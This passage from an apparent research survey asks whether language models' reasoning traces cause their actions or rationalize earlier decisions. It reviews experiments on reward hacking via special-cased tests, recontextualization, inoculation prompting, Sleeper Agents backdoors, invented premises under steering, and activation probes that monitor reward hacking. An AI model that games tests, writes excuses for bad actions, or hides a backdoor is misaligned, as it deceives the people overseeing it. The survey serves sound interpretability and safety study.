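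At 75 percent, a little reasoning prevented most of the drop. The drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, although this limit cut off most of the traces before they finished. In a separate run, 256 tokens of repeated dots or of one repeated sentence reduced the drop from 22.9 to about 15 points, though this effect was less certain. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from the content of the reasoning, and some may come from the presence of a reasoning section.

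One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mostly have changed how the model answers when it hasn't reasoned. The copy trained on both reasoning and action could test this. If it stayed biased with reasoning on at a 75 percent harmful share, the protection would depend on training without reasoning and might not apply to a model that reasons throughout training, as Howe and Carroll's models did.

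Kaplan also had a classifier judge the end of each trace and the answer that followed. After training on harmful advice only, 22 of 335 responses had an acceptable trace and a bad answer, and 5 had the reverse. The overall rates imply that both were bad in about 30 more, compared with about 6 of 350 after training on correct advice only. So the bias spread to the reasoning even though the training examples contained no reasoning, and more than half of the bad answers followed a bad trace. The other 22 bad answers are harder to attribute to a written excuse, because their traces were judged acceptable. These counts are rough, because nobody had checked the classifier's accuracy on reasoning.

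The training also made the model more likely to use up its 8,000 tokens before answering. The original model almost never did this, but it happened at least once on 30 percent of the prompts after training on correct advice and on 40 percent after training on harmful advice. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again, which may have made the bias look smaller, since the longest traces seemed to show more of it.

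### Honest code after thoughts of cheating

Evidence on the role of reasoning comes from an experiment that trained models only on honest actions. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case specially, which counted as a hack. When told to pass the tests even if this required special treatment, the model hacked 28 percent of the time.

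The researchers sampled ten responses per problem under these instructions and selected honest ones. A judge model filtered out hacks, and the researchers removed two or three that it had missed, leaving 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained GPT-4o-mini on the responses as though it had written them without being encouraged to cheat. They call this recontextualization.

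On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before. A control model trained on the same responses, but with the encouraging instruction left in, hacked less often. The honest code was the same in both cases, so the rise depended on the mismatch between the responses and the prompt.

A plausible reason is that the traces often discussed the tests. A judge found that the model mentioned the test cases in 50 percent of them, said it intended to pass the tests in 32 percent, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20 percent. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered writing a special condition for such errors, then decided to implement the correct logic first and wrote an ordinary minimum function. In another, it planned to return the wrong number to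 satisfy a test but wrote correct code.

The honest code counted towards the loss too, so this isn't training on traces alone. The trace taught the model to think about passing the tests, while the code taught it not to cheat after such thoughts. A calculation with invented numbers shows how hacking could still rise. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 5 percent of its traces and cheats in half of those cases, so its hack rate is 2.5 percent. If training raises the share of such traces to 40 percent and lowers the rate of cheating after them to 20 percent, the hack rate rises to 8 percent. If a model already thinks about the tests in 90 percent of its traces, training has much less room to raise that share, and the same fall in cheating from 50 to 20 percent lowers its hack rate from 45 to 18 percent.

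The experiment with other models fits this account. Training on GPT-4o-mini's recontextualized responses increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often before this training. In all of these models, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

The researchers also found that training on honest responses without the instruction led to nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the instruction left in. Training on hacks without the instruction led to the most hacking. A commenter objected that the first comparison makes the honest data look worse than it is. The commenter argued that the hack rate of a model trained on hacks with the instruction in place is a poor benchmark, because that model may simply learn to follow instructions.

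### Content or hidden statistics

The model may learn to hack from something other than the visible talk of tests. In subliminal learning, models can pass on a trait through statistical features of their text that have no apparent connection to that trait. A response written under pressure to cheat might contain such features in its reasoning trace, or even in its honest code.

The researchers expected a purely subliminal effect not to transfer to a different base model. Since recontextualization made a difference in every model they tried, they concluded that the visible content caused at least part of the effect. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data, so hidden features may have contributed there. The test is suggestive but can't rule out hidden features in the other models, because some traits might transfer subliminally between base models.

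Training on the honest code alone would be a more direct test. If hacking still rose, the traces would not be necessary for the increase. One commenter predicted that most of the increase would disappear without the traces, and another guessed that the code would have no subliminal effect. The researchers agreed that this experiment would be valuable. Another proposal was to keep the traces but select ones that don't mention tests. One of the researchers predicted that if this halved the share of traces mentioning tests, the effect would shrink by 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 percent in the other models. The study includes neither experiment.

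Commenters also disagreed about why training on honest endings failed to protect the model. One suggested that the model already had firm habits about what code to write but weaker habits about how to reason, so training changed the reasoning more. On this account, the changed reasoning then affected the code because the model tends to act consistently with its reasoning. Another suspected that the selection of examples contributed. Many of the honest responses would come from problems that are awkward to hack, and on those problems, mentioning a hack without carrying it out might be about as close to hacking as the model could get. The talk about tests also matters in the second explanation, but the result is partly due to the choice of problems.

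A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, changed the instructions in the opposite direction. The model wrote its responses under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then was trained on them under a more permissive one. This reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and writing code only to pass tests. Since the direction of the change matters, the original result probably didn't come merely from the disruption of changing the prompt. The follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect came through the reasoning traces.

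### A trace that explains the bad answer away

Training on a trace along with a bad action can also make the model behave better. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions, which can cause broader misbehaviour. Developers try to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as expected. In this study, the instruction described wrong trivia answers as a game and asked for normal, accurate help with everything else. The broader misbehaviour can return if the same instruction appears after training.

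To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers had Qwen3-32B write 6,000 wrong answers under this instruction, with a reasoning trace before each one. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 on the full responses and three on the answers with the reasoning removed. They then asked all six models unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with the inoculation instruction in place and reasoning switched off.

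| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Answers that Qwen wrote without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Answers that Qwen wrote after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| The same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues think the traces work like a longer inoculation prompt. A trace might say that the user wants an incorrect answer, which gives the model a harmless reason for the answer that follows. They found a similar but weaker effect when they trained Qwen3-32B.

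The masked loss suggests one way this could happen. Once the trace includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, a wrong answer is already likely, so training on the answer tokens changes the model little. In particular, it does little to turn the model into one that gives wrong answers for worse reasons. If so, the trace affects how much the model learns from the action, and the effect of training on both parts won't equal the sum of the effects of training on each alone.

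However, most of the improvement didn't come from training on the trace's words. Of the total fall of 15.3 points, 12.1 occurred with the reasoning removed. The researchers suggest that the empty reasoning tags in those examples had some effect. Qwen may also have written different answers after reasoning, in which case the first row would differ in its actions as well as its format. The cleanest comparison is between the last two rows, where the traces made a 3.2-point difference.

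Hubinger and colleagues had removed reasoning from training data in a similar way in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and some of these models first reasoned about deceiving their developers. In one variant, they deleted the reasoning from such a model's responses and trained a new model on what remained. Even after safety training, the new model still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Reasoning can therefore influence a model that never sees it, through the actions it helped to produce.

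### Teaching a behaviour and causing an action

These experiments show what a model can learn from training on a trace, but not what caused the action in the model that wrote it. In the programming experiment, the model wrote honest code after every trace in the training set, so thinking about the faulty tests didn't cause a hack in any of those responses. Training on the traces still seems to have helped make another copy of the model hack. Conversely, a model might depend on its trace to choose an action, yet training on that trace might do little to change a model that would have reasoned the same way anyway.

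A commenter on that experiment argued that training on a successful response makes its reasoning more common but doesn't necessarily strengthen the computation that produced the answer. The training may instead strengthen an easier route to the same action, such as the direct link from prompt to action that outcome rewards can create.

Suppose an experimenter trained a fresh copy of Llama on the excuses from Howe and Carroll's model, and the copy began to recommend the quick payoff only when it reasoned. This would show that the excuses can bias the copy's recommendations. Only a test on Howe and Carroll's model itself, such as a transplant, would show whether the excuses bias that model's recommendations too.

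Training on actions alone can teach a model to write such excuses without any reward for its reasoning. Their presence after reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that training selected them for their effect on the action. They could still affect the action, however they arose. Kaplan's model had no harmful training on its reasoning, yet switching the reasoning on changed what the model did.

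## Looking for the decision before the reasoning

To find out when a model decided, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. Experiments on the text can't show this. The swapped loan applications left open whether the trace merely stored an earlier decision, and TRACE's forced answers show only how soon a model can produce an action.

### Reading the internal state and changing it

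Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, or vector, for every token. A linear probe takes one of these vectors, $h$, and estimates the probability that the model will take a certain action:

$$\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

To train the probe, an experimenter runs the model on many prompts, records $h$ at the last token before the reasoning starts, and labels each vector with the action the model eventually took. Training finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best predict these labels. The experimenter then tests the probe on new prompts. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a random case where the model took the action than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

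A probe can predict an action from information that the model never uses. Steering tests for this. The experimenter averages the activations before one action and before the other, takes the difference $v$, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$v=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

If this changes the action much more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, the direction $v$ influences the action.

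### Calling a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues used both methods on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first reasoning token, their probes predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three of them. The predictions got worse about 5 percent of the way into the trace, then became almost perfect by the end. The probe's prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time, so the reasoning may have changed the choice in up to a fifth of cases.

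They then steered each model on 100 new requests per direction. With reasoning switched on, the strongest push flipped between 11 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model, the requests and the direction (their abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent). A push of similar size along an unrelated true-or-false direction flipped none. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded to one request by searching for a unisex salon in Pleasanton after five sentences of reasoning. When steered away from calling the tool, it considered whether it also needed the name of the state, reasoned for almost three times as long, and asked the user for more information.

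Two other models, acting as judges, classified how the steered reasoning differed from the original. They agreed on the classification of 161 flips towards a tool call and 88 flips away from one. In 108 of the flips towards a call, the model mainly invented facts, settings or wishes of the user, and in another 48 it noticed an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. In the flips away from a call, the model usually hesitated for longer, wavered, or argued smoothly for the other choice, and invention was the main feature of only 4. The type of rationalization therefore depends on the action, because calling an unsuitable tool often requires made-up details, while declining to call one only requires a doubt.

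Reasoning also made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. On one set of requests, the strongest push towards a call flipped 62 percent of choices with reasoning and 29 percent without. The push away from a call flipped 49 percent with reasoning and 18 percent without. If the push simply fixed the action, reasoning first shouldn't make it more effective. The push probably worked partly by biasing the reasoning, which then favoured the new action. However, the push was applied at every token, so the model also received many more pushes when it reasoned.

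### Answers with invented premises

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applied a similar method to four kinds of yes-or-no quiz question, using five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models, none of them trained specifically to reason. Probes on the models' activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step" predicted the answer almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, with AUROCs from 0.988 to 1.000. The AUROCs were only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

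The experimenters steered the models away from answers they had originally got right, which changed answers more often than random pushes of equal size did. The random pushes also had a considerable effect. At high strengths they flipped about half the answers, as one would expect from a model guessing between two options.

Some steered traces contained false premises that supported the new answer. Asked about a statement involving Lionel Messi, one model wrote that he was a basketball player. Other traces had true premises but an answer that didn't follow from them. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. The paper argues that in such cases the answer didn't come from the written reasoning. But the push was still active when the model produced its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly.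 The paper acknowledges this and suggests stopping the push before the final answer.

The invented premises are also offered as evidence that steering left the models' ability to reason intact, but a check of the classifications weakens this claim. Of 200 randomly chosen cases where steering had produced a wrong answer, the judge model classed 47 as having false premises but a valid conclusion, 40 as having true premises but an invalid conclusion, and 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. This incoherence became more common with stronger steering, so the weakly steered cases are better evidence.

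A high AUROC is weak evidence that a model is committed to its answer, as another result from the paper shows. On the anachronism questions, where the probes were nearly perfect, the experimenters replaced each model's reasoning with an edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. This changed 52 to 78 percent of answers. Even if the models had settled on an answer before reasoning, a contrary argument could usually overturn it.

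Steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model in the study, even on anachronisms, where a probe scored above 0.9. The paper's speculative explanation is that models trained by reinforcement learning rely more on their written reasoning. The model's architecture could also explain the failure. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues excluded it from their own steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique.

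### Predicting that a hint will succeed

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to predict motivated reasoning before it appeared. They gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, aligned if it would have chosen that answer anyway, and resistant if it kept a different answer. They left out traces that mentioned the hint.

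Their probes were more flexible than linear ones because they repeatedly learned which directions in the activations matter most for the prediction. Before any reasoning, these probes separated motivated responses from the other two kinds with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.82. They distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the entire trace. Probes at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, especially for Qwen and Gemma.

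The early probes may have detected the model's confidence, or a conflict between the hint and the answer it already favours, rather than a decision to follow the hint. A model that is sure of its answer will usually resist a hint, so a probe that measures confidence can predict resistance. Detecting a conflict may be enough to separate motivated from aligned responses. Both kinds of information could be present before the model has decided whether to follow the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't test whether the features their probes use cause the motivated reasoning, and they name steering as a next step.

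They also tracked how accurately a probe could identify the option the hint favoured. In one example with Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the trace, fell in the middle to near the 25 percent expected from guessing, and was 95 percent at the end. The hint was still in the prompt and later tokens could draw on it, so the model can't have lost the information. A probe applied to one token can therefore miss information that the model still has elsewhere.

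### Decisions that form during the reasoning

*Why2Speak* provides the clearest evidence that models do not always commit to a decision before reasoning. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 for a classifier that read only the text. The probe's score stayed close to the text classifier's for most of the trace, then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end.

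The study also checked that its probes could find an early decision if there was one. On a version of the model trained to output its decision immediately, without reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.997 at the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. In the reasoning version, a probe could identify before the trace what kind of help the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. The model had apparently understood the situation, but its activations gave little sign of whether it would speak.

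Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B chose to speak almost every time, so it needed a reasoning trace to usefully distinguish when to speak from when not to. The study then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct decisions and, in some runs, also rewarding dependence on its reasoning. The training barely changed when the probes could read the decision. It also barely improved the decisions, so these results are weak evidence about training that does give a model a strong bias.

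A sharp rise in the probe's score at the end doesn't rule out a decision stored elsewhere, because a probe that reads a single token can miss one, as the dip in Qwen's readable hint shows. The low score before the trace is better evidence than the high score after it, because the high score may only reflect what the model has already written.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) suggests that difficulty explains much of the disagreement between studies. It compared probes, forced early answers and a monitor reading the trace on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On easy questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, probes could read the final answer far earlier in the trace than the monitor could. On the hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond, which take several steps, the models seemed to work towards their answers in the trace.

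Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU but only up to 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's estimate changed substantially. A model that backtracks is therefore probably reconsidering its answer, even though much of the reasoning on easy questions adds nothing to the answer.

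The logic puzzles in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* fit this pattern, since the answer was hardest to read early where reasoning helped most. Howe and Carroll's task, a choice between a reward now and a larger one later, is more like the easy questions. An early decision is therefore plausible in their models, but nobody has looked for one.

### Why a readable decision may still be open

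An AUROC above 0.90 sounds like strong evidence of commitment, but honest deliberation can produce it too. Suppose half of the prompts lead a model to call a tool in 90 percent of its traces, and the other half in 10 percent. A probe that only recognises which half a prompt belongs to has an AUROC of

$$0.9\times0.9+\tfrac12\,(0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9)=0.90.$$

One trace in ten still ends in the choice that the prompt made less likely. If the model answers the same prompt 100 times, its activations before the trace are identical every time, so no probe on those activations can predict which traces will end that way. The probe can detect which choice is more likely, but the reasoning may still determine which one the model makes.

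The prompt's wording can raise the score further. One of the two request sets used by Esakkiraja and colleagues took ordinary solvable requests from one source and requests that the tools didn't fit from another. A probe could do well there by recognising which source a request came from, and they don't report how well the text alone predicts the choice. A text classifier is a useful comparison, but the activations before the trace depend only on the prompt, so a good enough classifier could match any probe. If a probe beats a simple text classifier, the model has already computed something that predicts the choice, but it hasn't necessarily made the choice yet.

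| What the probe may have read | How to check |
|---|---|
| A leaning that reasoning can overturn | Sample many traces per prompt and count how often the action differs |
| The difficulty of the question | Compare questions that the model answers equally reliably without a hint |
| The wording or source of the prompt | Train a classifier on the text alone, and test the probe within one kind of prompt |
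| Text the model has already written | Place the probe before the first reasoning token, or compare it with a classifier that reads the trace so far |
| Chance patterns in the data | Repeat with shuffled labels, and choose the layer on data separate from the test set |

Accuracy can be misleading when one action is rare. In *Why2Speak*, speaking was the right choice at about 13 percent of the decision points, so a classifier that always chose silence would be right about 87 percent of the time. AUROC avoids this problem because it compares the classifier's scores for cases where speaking was right with its scores for cases where silence was right.

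### Refusing and complying with harmful requests

Most of these results concern quiz answers or tool calls, where neither option is forbidden. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied whether a model refuses a request or complies, a choice that does involve rules. They used four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with 2,500 harmful prompts and a larger set of harmless ones. Four safety classifiers judged each final response.

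A probe on the first reasoning token predicted refusal or compliance with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.95 when harmful and harmless prompts were analysed separately. Pooling the two sets gave 0.90 to 0.97, perhaps because the probe could then also use the difference in topic. The text comparison used only the first word of the reasoning, which was nearly useless for prediction except in GPT-OSS-20B, where it helped slightly. This shows that the signal isn't in that word, but not how much a classifier could predict from the request itself.

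Ri and colleagues also tested how soon the outcome settled. They cut traces at several points, sampled eight final responses after each cut, and recorded the share $q$ that were refusals. They measured disagreement as the average of $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. After the first fifth of the trace, the average was below 0.2, compared with the 0.875 expected if each response were a coin flip.

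They conclude that the reasoning mostly completes a path set at the start. The measure alone can't establish this, because it only compares responses that follow the same cut. If all eight responses were refusals after a fifth of the trace and all eight were compliant after all of it, the disagreement would be zero both times, even though the decision had changed. The first fifth of a trace may also contain the argument that led to the decision, in which case the reasoning text did produce the decision, but early.

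A separate comparison gives more direct support. Turning on reasoning left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. Where the outcome changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three tended to comply with both more often, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often.

They then looked for places where a trace switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and found them in 15 to 34 percent of traces. For each switch, they sampled 100 final responses from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches made no statistically significant difference, and about three quarters came when at least 95 percent of responses already had the same outcome. When a switch did make a significant difference, the outcome moved in the same direction as the text 87 to 98 percent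 of the time.

Further training can change how early the outcome can be predicted. Safety training on reasoning from outside sources lowered the first-token AUROC by 0.11 on average, while training on the model's own reasoning left it about the same. None of this training rewarded models for breaking a rule, so the results show how models ordinarily handle harmful requests, not how a model that has learned to excuse rule-breaking would handle them.

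### Signals of reward hacking

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) come closest to studying rule-breaking learned from reward. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on a dataset of responses that game the scoring of ordinary tasks. They describe this in the main text as fine-tuning on examples but report in an appendix that they used GRPO, so the role of reward isn't clear.

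Researchers trained two versions of each model, one entirely on reward hacks and the other on ordinary instructions. They converted the activations of both into features, only a few of which are active at once, and trained a classifier on these features to tell the two versions apart. They then applied the classifier to versions trained on mixtures containing 5 to 90 percent reward hacks, averaging its estimates over all the tokens of a response. When these versions answered directly, the classifications matched GPT-4o's judgments of the answers with F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95.

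The timing of the signal depended on the model. In Llama, it was strongest early in the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen, it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when hacks made up only 5 or 10 percent of the training data, and was more even when they made up a larger share. These patterns persisted across reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens.

The classifier learned to recognise which version of the model was running, not whether that version was about to hack in a particular response, so its results don't establish that Llama decides to hack early and Qwen decides late. The version trained on hacks may have distinctive activations from the first token even when it goes on to answer honestly. Qwen's late rise could reflect a decision or the hacking text it has just written. Finding when a model decides would require a probe trained to distinguish responses where a single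 version hacked from responses where it didn't.

Asking for written reasoning strengthened the signal in some versions trained on data with 5 or 10 percent hacks, especially those based on Llama and Falcon, but not in versions trained on ordinary instructions. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they didn't steer the models to test whether the signal caused any hacking.

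### Testing a model that has learned an excuse

An experimenter could combine these methods to test Howe and Carroll's model. By the end of training, it may recommend the quick payoff so consistently that a probe has too few contrasting cases to learn from. The experimenter could instead use a checkpoint from partway through training, when the model still sometimes follows the constitution. The probe would have to be applied before the first word of reasoning, because the main instructions tell the model to begin by stating what it wants. Fitting a second probe to the original model on the same prompts would show how much of the predictability existed before this training.

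The next step would be to steer the checkpoint away from the quick payoff only while it reads the prompt, so that early and late influences aren't mixed. As with a changed prompt, the experimenter can then measure the indirect effect by pasting traces from the steered model into the unsteered one, and the direct effect by giving the steered model traces it wrote without steering. Steering by the same amount in unrelated directions would show how much of either effect comes from merely disturbing the model. Checking that the steered traces still make sense would help with this too.

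Suppose steering makes the model read the constitution fairly and recommend the delayed payoff, and its new traces have the same effect on the unsteered model. The internal leaning would then be a cause of the excuses and would affect the action through them. If the steered model recommends the delayed payoff even after its old excuses, the leaning also affects the action independently of the text. In both cases, the experimenter would still have to sample many traces from each prompt to find out whether the leaning had settled the choice in advance or only made one outcome more likely.
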